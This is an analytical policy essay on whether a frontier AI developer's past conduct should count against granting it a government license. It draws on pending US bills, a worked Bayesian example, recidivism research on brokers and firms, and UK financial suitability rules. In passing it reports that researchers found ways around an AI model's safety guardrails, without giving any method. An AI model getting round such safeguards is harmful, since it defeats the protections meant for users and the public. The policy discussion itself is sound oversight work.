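# Past conduct of an AI developer as grounds for denying a frontier license

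## What it means to license an AI developer, and where the law stands

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Legislators and scholars in the United States have proposed requiring such companies to hold a frontier license, which is government permission to train or release their most capable models. The public authority that would grant the license and oversee the holder afterwards is called the supervisor. Most of what the supervisor would examine is technical, but the applicant's past conduct may also matter. The company may have broken public promises about safety, given officials a misleading account of its models, or gone through a governance crisis. Such conduct, so far as anyone can establish it and attribute it to the applicant, makes up the company's record, and the supervisor would have to decide whether a bad record is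 reason enough to refuse a license.

As of December 2026, no American law requires a frontier license. The question of whether past conduct should be grounds for denying one therefore concerns a power that Congress may or may not create, and an informal practice of federal approval that has developed in the meantime.

### Licensing a company, a model or a training run

Under a licensing system, the legislature forbids an activity to everyone and empowers an authority to permit it to applicants who meet certain conditions. A person who drives without a license therefore breaks the law however well she drives. Under most other regulation, companies may act without prior permission, and the state punishes them if they break a rule or cause harm. Registration, like licensing, requires a company to file papers with an agency, but an official who only keeps a register usually has no power to refuse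 anyone.

A government could license the AI company, approve each model, or require a permit for each large training run. Licensing the company means judging its people, security, finances and honesty, then supervising it for as long as it holds the license, roughly as banking law does. A government could instead approve each model before release, much as medicines regulators approve a drug. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill covered in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), took this approach. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing program, and a developer could not sell an advanced system across state lines until the system met the safety criteria. A training permit would apply earlier, before the model exists.

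A developer's record can matter more when a license is required before a training run than when it is required only for the finished model. Evaluators can test a finished model for dangerous abilities. Before training, they have only a plan, a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and the company's commitment to stop if the results are bad. How well the company kept earlier commitments is then some of the best evidence available. Approving a finished model still requires a good deal of trust in the developer, because testing may last weeks while the developer goes on running the model for a year or more. During that time, the developer decides who gets access, guards the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft, and is responsible for reporting incidents.

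A fair objection to entity-level assessment, which judges the company rather than a particular model, is that a company's honesty doesn't determine whether its models are dangerous. A government worried about danger might do better to measure it directly. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of the current bills, wants a system in which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", according to her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The more a government can rely on its own testers and its own access to the models, the less it needs to know about a company's character. But it is hard to see how any government could avoid relying on developers entirely, because outside testers still need them to disclose which models exist, what internal tests found and what has changed since the last visit.

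Under a licensing law, the applicant normally has to prove its case. The federal Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, puts the burden of proof in formal hearings on whoever proposes an order, unless another statute provides otherwise, and it treats the grant of a license as an order. The rule also makes practical sense, because the applicant wants an exception to a general ban and holds nearly all the relevant information. If the agency had to prove that the applicant was unsafe, a company could improve its chances by disclosing less. The drawback is that doubt counts against the applicant, and some of that doubt may rest on untested accusations. When an agency seeks to revoke a license, it is proposing the order and therefore bears the burden.

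Many licensing systems include a fit-and-proper test, a legal test of whether an applicant has the honesty, competence and resources to hold a license. The best-known example is in financial regulation, where the United Kingdom applies a version called suitability. To assess competence and resources, a regulator looks mostly at the present, checking whether the company employs enough qualified people and can pay for the safeguards it describes. Past conduct is mainly used to assess honesty, often called integrity or character, because a regulator has few other ways to judge it. But past conduct can also be evidence about competence, since a company that missed its own deadline for publishing a safety test may have been badly organized rather than deceptive.

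### The three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress at the start of December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, including those that penalize false statements about AI risk.

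Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Under it, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff announced the bill on December 3, according to his press release, as carried by Targeted News Service.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is a Republican, which makes it the only bipartisan proposal of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, including for internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how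 fast their models' capabilities grow. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Maloy came close to placing the burden of proof on companies when she defended the idea, saying they "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the core of that draft as a separate bill seven weeks later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the date as July 23 and the number as H.R. 9925. Trahan released a summary of an updated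 version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The July text would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI, but the updated version drops that approach.

| Bill | Status | Permission before release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3, 2026 | Required for advanced models | Independent verification organizations |
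| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models must meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Government evaluators inside companies |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced July 23, 2026 | None; the Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders | Licensed verification organizations, for the largest developers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary released November 19, 2026 | No binding federal safety standards; the government can block dangerous models | Independent verification organizations |

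The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a license for the organizations that verify developers' safeguards, but not for developers themselves. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sorts developers into tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer also has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a very large developer, those thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework (a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models), comply with it, and pay for an annual independent audit of that compliance. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge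 whether their safeguards are good enough.

Nothing in that summary makes training or releasing a model conditional on the developer's past conduct. Developers would not have to show honesty or competence to register, and the summary describes no power to refuse registration. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model, but only after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, whereas under a licensing system the developer has to justify its application. If a company had a history of misleading officials, the Secretary might be quicker to believe a warning about its model, but that history would not be a ground for an order.

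The position is less clear for the other two bills. Hashim and colleagues mention no criterion about a developer's record in either, but their comparison is short and may have omitted one. They describe both as regimes for approving or blocking models. A regulator with wide discretion to decide whether a release is "unacceptably dangerous" could argue that the developer's reliability affects the danger, since the safeguards work only if the company maintains them. A developer refused on that ground would probably argue in court that Congress had authorized the regulator to judge the model, not the company. If the drafters want a company's record to count, they would be wise to say so in the bill.

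The auditors' license shows what such a clause could look like. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an organization applying to become an IVO would submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if the plan proved materially misleading or inaccurate, or if the organization departed from it in a way that materially impaired its work. In law, a fact is material if it could have changed the decision of the person relying on it. If these two grounds applied to a developer's safety framework instead of an auditor's plan, they would come close to covering misleading statements and broken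 commitments, the conduct most often discussed in connection with AI companies.

Under the bill, an auditor licensed as an IVO would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and could show that the failure came from the developer's refusal to act. To make that defense, the auditor would have to document the developer's misconduct in some detail. The developer could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its duties under the Act, but it would have no license to revoke. The bill would therefore produce a good record of how developers behave, through published audits and assessment reports, but would not give any official the power to refuse permission based on that record.

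### Federal approval without a licensing law

While Congress debates, the executive branch already reviews new models. The Commerce Department made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (California Insider, *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*). In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to Mills (2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

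In practice the reviews seem to have become something stronger. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which implies that developers already wait for federal approval before a major release. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Mills describes a more coercive step in June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around the models' safety guardrails. That account comes from a small trade outlet and deserves some caution. If it is accurate, a weakness in the models prompted the requirement, and nothing in the account suggests that officials were judging the company's honesty.

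An informal approval of this kind makes it hard to tell what role a developer's record plays. A licensing statute would normally list its criteria and let a refused applicant appeal, but officials negotiating a voluntary review can let a company's reputation influence them, favorably or not, without having to state it as a reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the executive order, warns against accepting what AI systems produce on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A developer's reputation, good or bad, is likewise a weak basis for trusting or distrusting it if nobody has checked the evidence behind that reputation.

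### Proposals that leave room for the test

The idea of licensing AI developers is older than any of these bills, and parts of the industry supported it for a time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models around the time of the first AI safety summit in 2023. Political interest then moved towards investment and adoption. According to CSIS, the remaining agreement centred on having companies write and publish safety frameworks, a much lighter duty than holding a license.

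The most cited academic case for licensing from that period is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues. It presents licensing as a preventive alternative to punishing violations afterward and points to aviation, banking and drug manufacturing as industries that already require licenses. It considers requiring permission for deployment and, earlier, for development, and argues that licensing is justified only for the riskiest AI activities. It also distinguishes between licensing an activity and licensing the entity that carries it out. A fit-and-proper test is easiest to include in entity licensing, though an activity permit can include one if the statute requires the supervisor to ask who will carry out the activity.

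In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, turned the idea of licensing into model legislation, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It proposed a new federal agency and a permit system for the AI systems of greatest concern. Anyone drafting a permit system has to specify what the agency must consider, including whether a developer's history counts and for how much, which the academic literature could leave open.

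In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan considered how the law should choose whom to regulate. Rules that apply to any model above a certain amount of training computation can go out of date quickly as training methods change, so they suggested a trigger based on the developer, such as its total spending on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act similarly uses spending tiers, alongside a computing threshold. But an entity-based trigger decides only which companies the rules cover. A law can select companies by their budgets without assessing their character, which is roughly what the July FRONTIER text does. Anyone who wants an entity-level assessment still has to argue for it separately.

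Peter Wills has argued for supervising frontier developers much as regulators supervise banks. Officials would keep up a continuing relationship with each company, have broad access to its internal information and use considerable discretion in responding to what they find. Supervision would also produce a record of the company's conduct. By the time a license came up for renewal, the supervisor would know from its own dealings whether the company had volunteered bad news and fixed the problems it had agreed to fix. The supervisor would lack this knowledge when deciding the first round of licenses, because every large developer now operating built up its record before any licensing duty existed. It would have to rely on promises the companies made voluntarily and events that outsiders pieced together.

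## What a company's past conduct can show about its future conduct

A supervisor could give weight to those promises and events for three reasons. They may help it predict whether the company will break the duties that come with a license (prediction). They may affect how much it should trust the safety evidence in the company's application (credibility). And companies may behave better now if they know that their conduct will count later (deterrence). These reasons need different kinds of evidence and can lead to different decisions about the same applicant.

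### Prediction, credibility and deterrence

A regulator that uses a developer's record to predict its future conduct treats a past lapse as a sign of a problem that may remain, such as weak internal controls or leaders who put release dates ahead of disclosure. If that problem has since been fixed, the lapse loses most of its predictive value.

Credibility matters because a frontier developer runs many of the tests on its own models and reports the results to the supervisor. A developer that misdescribed the tests on an earlier model gives the supervisor reason to doubt its account of the new one, even if the new model is harmless. The supervisor might then repeat the tests itself instead of refusing the license. The US medicines regulator's rule on untrustworthy data rests on similar reasoning.

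Deterrence is meant to influence companies that have not yet misbehaved. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers under authority from Congress, applied this reasoning in a rule that lets it require brokerage firms with poor records to set aside money they cannot withdraw without permission. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice* (2019), which proposed the rule, the deposit should be large enough to change a firm's behavior but not large enough to force it out of business.

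Firms seem to respond to the rule. In Rozen's *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*, one adviser to brokerage firms reports that most have gone to great lengths to stay well below its threshold. But a firm can stay below the threshold without treating customers better. The 2019 proposal let a firm that crossed it for the first time escape by dismissing enough staff within 30 business days. AI developers might find a similar way out, such as making fewer public promises so that they have fewer to break.

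Fines may deter large companies poorly. *The Cost of Doing Business* (Lund and Sarin, 2020) found that public companies that offended repeatedly were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their assets and revenue. Losing a license would be harder to absorb than a fine, which is a reason to consider past conduct in licensing, but it is uncertain how well this would deter misconduct. According to *Crime and Punishment*, a study of corporate prosecutions, there is little empirical evidence even on how prosecutors' settlements affect companies' later behavior. Counting conduct from before a licensing law can't deter that conduct, but it can warn developers about their future conduct.

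All three reasons differ from punishment, which should be in proportion to the past wrong. A licensing decision should be in proportion to the risk, so a company that has paid its fine may still be a bad risk, and one that committed a serious wrong may be a good risk if it has since removed the cause. A supervisor can also consider lawful conduct that a court would have no basis for punishing, such as breaking a voluntary commitment.

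In practice, refusing a license is hard to separate from punishment, because refusal could cost a developer far more than any fine. Lund and Sarin argue that retribution and incapacitation (stopping an offender from acting) make less sense when the offender is a legal entity. But refusing a frontier license does stop a company from doing the one activity that worries the government. If the supervisor can't explain how a past event bears on prediction, credibility or deterrence, the refusal is probably a punishment, and a company facing punishment would normally have the protections of a court.

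### How much one lapse should change the supervisor's mind

Suppose that 10% of firms would conceal material safety facts from a supervisor. Suppose also that 60% of those firms, and 15% of the others, have a certain kind of lapse in their past, such as a missed safety commitment. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers.

Among 1,000 such firms, 100 would conceal, and 60 of those have the lapse. Of the 900 that would not conceal, 135 have it. That makes 195 firms with the lapse, of which 60, or about 31%, would conceal. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

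P(conceals | lapse) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.195 ≈ 0.31

The lapse roughly triples the probability that a firm would conceal information from the supervisor, but more than two-thirds of the firms with a lapse would still tell the truth. A supervisor that refused all of them would turn away 135 honest firms to stop 60 that would conceal information. It would also license the 40 firms that would conceal information but have no past lapse.

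Now suppose the supervisor finds a second lapse. Lapses are four times as common among concealing firms (60% against 15%), so each independent lapse multiplies the odds of concealment by four. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 4 to 9 after the first lapse and reach 16 to 9 after the second, which is a 64% probability that the firm conceals.

This calculation is wrong if both lapses share a cause. Suppose a company rushed a release to beat a competitor, and so published its safety report late and skipped an outside test it had promised. A supervisor who knows about the late report would not be very surprised by the skipped test, whether or not the company is a concealing firm. If, among firms that already have one such lapse, 80% of concealing firms and 60% of the others have a second, the second lapse multiplies the odds by only 1.33. The probability that the company is a concealing firm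 then rises from 31% to 37%. If the second lapse always follows from the first, the probability stays at 31%.

| What the supervisor knows | Probability that the firm would conceal |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its past | 10% |
| No lapse | 5% |
| One lapse | 31% |
| Two lapses, treated as independent | 64% |
| Two lapses, partly from the same cause | 37% |
| Two lapses, the second an automatic result of the first | 31% |

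Two lapses can count as separate evidence of a willingness to conceal even if that willingness caused both, because the calculation already allows for this. Counting them separately is a mistake when they share some other cause, such as a rushed release. Supervisors can make a similar mistake by counting a press report, a lawsuit and an official inquiry as three pieces of evidence when all of them concern one event. To prevent this, FINRA's proposal lets staff remove duplicate entries that involve the same customer and the same matter.

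A past lapse also makes a developer's safety reports less credible. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the developer reports that it passed its safety tests. Safe models always pass. An honest developer would catch and report a dangerous model 90% of the time, while a concealing one would always report a pass. If the supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer conceals, the reported pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 4.5%. If a single past lapse has raised the supervisor's estimate of concealment to 31%, the same report lowers the chance of danger only to 8.6%, nearly twice the remaining risk for the same model.

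### Evidence on individuals

The largest studies of repeat misconduct follow people rather than companies. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) traced about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. FINRA requires advisers to disclose complaints, disciplinary action and similar events in 23 categories. The paper counted only six of these categories as misconduct, including regulatory and criminal offenses and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favor.

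In any one year, 0.6% of advisers received a new misconduct disclosure. Advisers with an earlier disclosure were about five times as likely as the average adviser to receive another, even when compared with people at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Their risk fell from 11% one year after a disclosure to roughly 4% after five years and 1.5% after nine, so an old disclosure still predicted new misconduct, but much less strongly than a recent one. Even in the first year, 89% of these advisers received no new disclosure.

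Among advisers with a record of misconduct, 27% had two or more disclosures. Egan and colleagues' 2019 article puts the share at roughly one-third. If misconduct were random across advisers, it would be about 2%. The researchers considered whether one offense might have produced several disclosures, which is the shared-cause problem again. They counted all of an adviser's disclosures within a year as one and argued that related complaints could not explain a higher risk nine years later. That seems right, although related complaints might explain some of the very high risk in the first year or two.

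Egan and colleagues also compare advisers with doctors. Adviser misconduct and medical malpractice each occur at a rate of roughly 1% a year, but malpractice touches more than half of American physicians over a career. A malpractice claim therefore does little to separate bad doctors from good ones, since a record is informative only where some people lapse much more often than others.

FINRA's own economists reached a similar result with a narrower measure of harm. In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?*, Qureshi and Sokobin (2015) followed 181,133 brokers, all first registered in 2000 or later, up to 2013. They counted a customer complaint as harm only if it led to an award or to a settlement above a minimum size. They used each broker's disciplinary, financial and employment history to predict which brokers would cause harm. The 20% with the highest predicted risk accounted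 for more than 55% of the cases of harm.

Adding information about harm caused by a broker's coworkers improved the predictions, which suggests that the workplace matters as well as the person. The predictions did not improve with information about undisclosed disciplinary matters, such as internal reviews and closed or dismissed investigations. But Egan and colleagues found that advisers with a pending customer dispute were more likely to have committed misconduct than advisers with no disputes. So an open allegation may carry some information, while one that an authority has examined and dropped seems to carry little. At least for brokers, this is some evidence for keeping allegations separate from findings in a record.

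Qureshi and Sokobin acknowledge that they could study only detected harm, and that their results do not show what caused it. They also excluded brokers with few state registrations, assuming they rarely dealt with the public. SLCG Economic Consulting, which repeated the analysis, objects that this left out 85% of brokers, including those most likely to have offended. The objection mainly concerns how common misconduct is, and does less to undermine the finding that past events help predict it.

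### Evidence on firms

An applicant for a frontier license would be a company, so studies of firms are more relevant, though there are fewer good ones. Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, used the disclosures that investment firms must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Past regulatory and legal violations, conflicts of interest and monitoring arrangements all helped to predict fraud. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of fraud cases and over 40% of the money lost, but the other 71% of cases happened at the remaining firms. Past violations explain only part of that result, since the model also used the other disclosures.

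A model often fits the data used to build it better than later data. Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) therefore tested the same model on frauds that came to light after the 2012 article, and it still had significant predictive power. They also found that fraud by rogue employees was easier to predict than firm-wide fraud, although the model could predict both to some degree. That difference makes the model less helpful for assessing AI developers, because a decision to withhold safety results from the government would more likely come from the top of the company than from a rogue employee.

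FINRA tested its proposed rule on past data. It worked out which brokerage firms the criteria would have flagged at the end of each year, then counted the new disciplinary events, complaints and similar entries that followed. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-17 Attachment D* (2019), the criteria would have flagged 89 of 4,140 firms in 2013. Over the next five years, those firms had 6.3 times as many new events per registered person as other firms did. For the 67 firms the criteria would have flagged in 2016, the ratio over two years was 9.2. In its summary of the research in the Federal Register (2020), FINRA wrote that past events involving a firm or individual can predict similar ones later.

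Those ratios warrant some caution. They combine events at the firm with events involving its brokers, so they partly repeat the findings on individuals. Some of the new events came to light after the cut-off date but may have happened before it. A regulator also tends to look harder at firms it already distrusts, so it will find more there. At least 90% of the flagged firms had no more than 150 registered people, so they were very different from a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

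Egan and colleagues also found that when the share of a firm's advisers with new misconduct rose by one percentage point in one year, the share the next year was about a third of a point higher. Misconduct was about 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a misconduct record. However, the researchers knew only who ran each firm in 2015 and left out firms that had closed by then.

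Research on corporate crime covers larger companies and more serious conduct, but its numbers are harder to use. *Recidivism Revealed* (Connor, 2010) identified 389 companies that took part in international price-fixing more than once between 1990 and 2009. Because that sample includes only repeat offenders, it can't show how likely a first offender is to offend again. According to Crime and Justice News' *DOJ Takes 'Carrots and Sticks' Approach to Corporate Crime*, 10% to 20% of the significant corporate criminal cases the Justice Department resolves involve repeat offenders. That share of offenders who had offended before can be very different from the share of past offenders who will offend again, which is what a supervisor needs to know.

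Lund and Sarin found that repeat offending by public companies was rising, and they kept that finding in the published version, *Corporate Crime and Punishment*. They also note that the US government does not collect data on how much corporate crime occurs. The repeat offenders in their study were much larger than other offenders, and those in Connor's were mostly diversified multinationals. Big companies have more divisions in which something can go wrong, so part of what looks like bad character may just reflect their size.

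*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, some offended often and others never did. The studies found some groups of companies whose offending changed over time and others whose offending stayed the same. This resembles the pattern among advisers more than the pattern among doctors, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use records. But most of the studies looked at only one or two types of offense, so they provide little evidence on whether a company that breaks one kind of rule will later break another.

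### From brokers to frontier developers

Nobody could run a study like these on frontier developers, because there are too few of them. Egan and colleagues had about eight million yearly observations of advisers, whereas CAISI, the federal testing body, has agreements with five AI companies. If three of those five had broken a safety promise, and a statistician treated the five as a random sample of possible developers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The numbers in the Bayesian example can't be estimated reliably for the same reason, and the result depends heavily on them. If honest developers had the lapse 45% of the time instead of 15%, a single lapse would raise the probability of concealment from 10% to only about 13%. As with the doctors, lapses would then be so common that one more would do little to distinguish one developer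 from another.

There are too few AI developers to score them the way FINRA scores brokers. The small sample matters less when a supervisor judges one company by studying closely what happened there. With so few applicants, the supervisor can read the internal documents, interview the people involved and find out why a promise was broken, which researchers studying a million financial advisers could not do. The finance studies are still useful as a rough guide. They give some reason to think that misconduct tends to recur, and good reason to be wary of treating any one offender as certain to repeat it. Judging whether a developer is credible also takes less statistical evidence than predicting its conduct. If a developer has knowingly given officials false test results, the supervisor can decide to check the next set without industry-wide statistics.

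FINRA's criteria would be hard to apply to frontier developers. They cover the past five years, divide most kinds of event by a firm's number of brokers, and compare each firm only with others of similar size. Some frontier developers have barely existed for five years, and there is no agreed number by which to divide their lapses. A developer that has released twenty models and made fifty public commitments has had many more chances to fail than a newcomer with one model. The supervisor should therefore count the commitments a company kept as well as those it broke, and should not treat a newcomer's clean record as proof of reliability.

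A company's leaders may also have changed since the lapse. Covington (2022), a law firm, summarized a Justice Department policy under which successive settlements with the same company are "generally disfavored", particularly when the conduct, personnel and entities overlap. A licensing supervisor could similarly ask whether the people who made the earlier decision still hold power. But new leaders don't always change how a company behaves. The finding about brokers' coworkers suggests that a firm's habits affect the people who work there, and a new chief executive may face the same commercial pressure to release early.

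It is hardest to predict from past lapses whether a developer will cause the harms that a frontier license exists to prevent. In the financial studies, researchers mostly used past complaints and violations to predict future ones. No developer's model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that the current bills define, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, so nobody can check whether a broken promise makes one more likely. Kluin and colleagues offer a way to think about this gap, based on how many types of rule a company breaks. If it keeps breaking one type, the cause is probably specific, such as a lack of expertise in that area. If it breaks many types, the cause is more likely its culture or structure, and the supervisor has more reason to expect new kinds of violation.

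Lund and Sarin describe a case in which a company's later trouble did arise in a different part of its business. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility PG&E exploded and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company in 2016, after prosecutors presented evidence that it had ignored known threats to its pipelines and misled investigators. The court fined PG&E $3 million and placed it on five years' probation under a monitor. Less than two years later, its power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people. The equipment was different, but there were signs that the company had again known of problems beforehand. A single case is weak evidence, especially when the company runs so much hazardous equipment.

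Forecasts based on an AI developer's past conduct are more defensible when they are narrow. Past concealment is reasonable evidence that a company may conceal information again, and a broken testing commitment is reasonable evidence that it may skip another test. But a supervisor who concludes that a developer is likely to hide a failed test still needs technical evidence about how dangerous the model could be.

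## How financial regulators judge a firm's integrity

Financial regulators already refuse licenses because of an applicant's past conduct. The United Kingdom has a detailed written test for firms, and a specialist tribunal publishes its reasons when an applicant challenges the result. American bank regulators write down less and rely more on what their own examiners have found. A fraud at BCCI, an international bank, led both countries to tighten their rules.

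### The British suitability condition

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses most British financial firms and shares responsibility for banks and insurers with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Before the FCA gives a firm permission to operate, it must ensure that the firm will meet a set of threshold conditions and go on meeting them. One of these is suitability. Under Schedule 6 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the firm must be "a fit and proper person having regard to all the circumstances". The schedule lists seven of those circumstances:

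- the firm's connections with other people
- the nature and complexity of its business
- the need for it to conduct its affairs properly, with regard to consumers and the integrity of the financial system
- its record of giving the FCA information
- the skills, experience and probity of its managers
- whether its managers will run it soundly and prudently
- the risk that someone could use the business for financial crime

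The FCA considers past conduct mainly by looking at the firm's managers and the firm's dealings with the FCA. Managers must "have acted and may be expected to act with probity", so the FCA has to look at their record as well as their promises. It must also consider whether the firm has complied with requests for information, and "the manner of that compliance", so resisting a request can count against a firm even if it eventually hands over everything. *Schedule 6 Threshold Conditions* sets nearly the same test for firms that the PRA also regulates, but leaves out sound and prudent management, which is the PRA's responsibility.

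The FCA's *COND 2.5 Suitability*, the handbook guidance on this condition, gives twenty examples of what the FCA may consider. The first is whether the firm has dealt openly and cooperatively with the FCA and its other regulators. A separate rule, Principle 11, requires licensed firms to disclose anything about themselves that the regulator would reasonably expect to know. This duty of candor covers even facts that nobody has asked about.

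The FCA may consider criminal convictions, including some old ones that the law otherwise treats as spent. It may also consider investigations by other regulators, exchanges and professional bodies, taking into account how the firm was involved and how the investigation ended. That seems sensible given the finding that closed or dismissed investigations of American brokers did not improve predictions of harm. The FCA may also consider whether another authority has refused or revoked the firm's license.

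The guidance also covers breaches of codes of practice and industry standards. The FCA considers the status of the code and the nature of the breach, such as whether the firm "flouted or ignored" the code. This is probably the closest parallel in financial regulation to the problem of voluntary commitments in AI. A firm can damage its standing by breaking a standard that is not law, but the breach counts for less if the standard had little authority or the firm made a real attempt to follow it.

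Much of the rest of the FCA's suitability test concerns the firm as it is now. The FCA looks at whether the board has the right range of skills, whether internal reporting systems work, and whether hiring policies would keep out dishonest people. A firm could therefore fail even if everyone in it were honest. A firm with a poor record can also help its case by showing that it has replaced the controls that failed.

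### Whose conduct counts as the firm's

The FCA says it focuses on the suitability of the firm itself, but doubts about people connected with the firm can make it unsuitable. In a very small firm, the firm's suitability is hard to separate from that of its people. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA issued a decision notice refusing an application from Ancean Limited, whose sole director had run another firm, SVS Securities. The FCA believed he had set up a structure at SVS that disguised how the firm was using pension money, and had given misleading answers to a pension operator who asked about it. An applicant can challenge such a notice before the Upper Tribunal, so the notice alone establishes only what the FCA believed.

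Judging a larger company's integrity requires deciding when an employee's conduct is also the company's. This was one of the issues in the Upper Tribunal's *Rangecourt SA v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a case about a bank formerly called Banque Havilland. A director and employees had prepared a document describing a strategy of market manipulation, and the tribunal had to decide whether preparing it was part of the bank's business. According to *Upper Tribunal/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the tribunal upheld the FCA's decision that the bank, its former London chief executive and a former employee had acted without integrity. The bank's fine was £4 million. Although the case concerned a penalty rather than a license application, a frontier developer's supervisor would face the same issue if one team had hidden a test result and the company denied responsibility.

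### The test for individuals

Senior managers and certain other staff must pass a separate test, FIT. The FCA's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria* divides it into honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The regulator applies the test to senior managers, while firms apply it to many of their own staff. The version of the FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* in force since September 1, 2026 lists, among the matters to consider, whether a person has been "candid and truthful" with every regulatory body. Most of the other matters resemble those for firms, but the FCA sometimes also considers an individual's private life.

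The test for individuals is more explicit about time and rehabilitation. The FCA's *Non-Financial Misconduct (No 2) Instrument 2025*, which introduced much of the test's new text, lists factors to consider when someone has broken a regulatory rule. They include whether the person was dishonest or knew that the conduct was a breach, how long ago it happened, whether it was part of a pattern, and how relevant it is to the proposed role. The person's later behavior also matters, including any training, other steps to address the cause, remorse, and "insight into the seriousness of the breach".

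COND 2.5 has no such list for firms. The words "all the circumstances" allow the FCA to consider how old a firm's misconduct is and what the firm has done about it, but the guidance doesn't say how much credit a firm can expect. Anyone drafting a test for AI developers could adapt the list for individuals. A supervisor could check whether the company admits what happened, can explain why, and has changed the process or replaced the people responsible, rather than look for remorse, which would be odd to expect of a company.

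The cases suggest that regulators are slow to discount past dishonesty, especially when the person denies it or later problems look similar. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Ashraf Wealth Management confirmed the regulator's refusal to license the firm because of concerns about the adviser who would run it. In 2015 a previous firm, St James's Place, had dismissed the adviser, who admitted fabricating documents for its internal investigation. Ashraf applied for its license seven years later, in 2022. By then another company had withdrawn the adviser's permission to handle a type of pension work because of the quality of that work, and in an interview with the FCA the adviser did not seem to appreciate how serious the problems were. The tribunal agreed that the lack of transparency justified concern about Ashraf's suitability.

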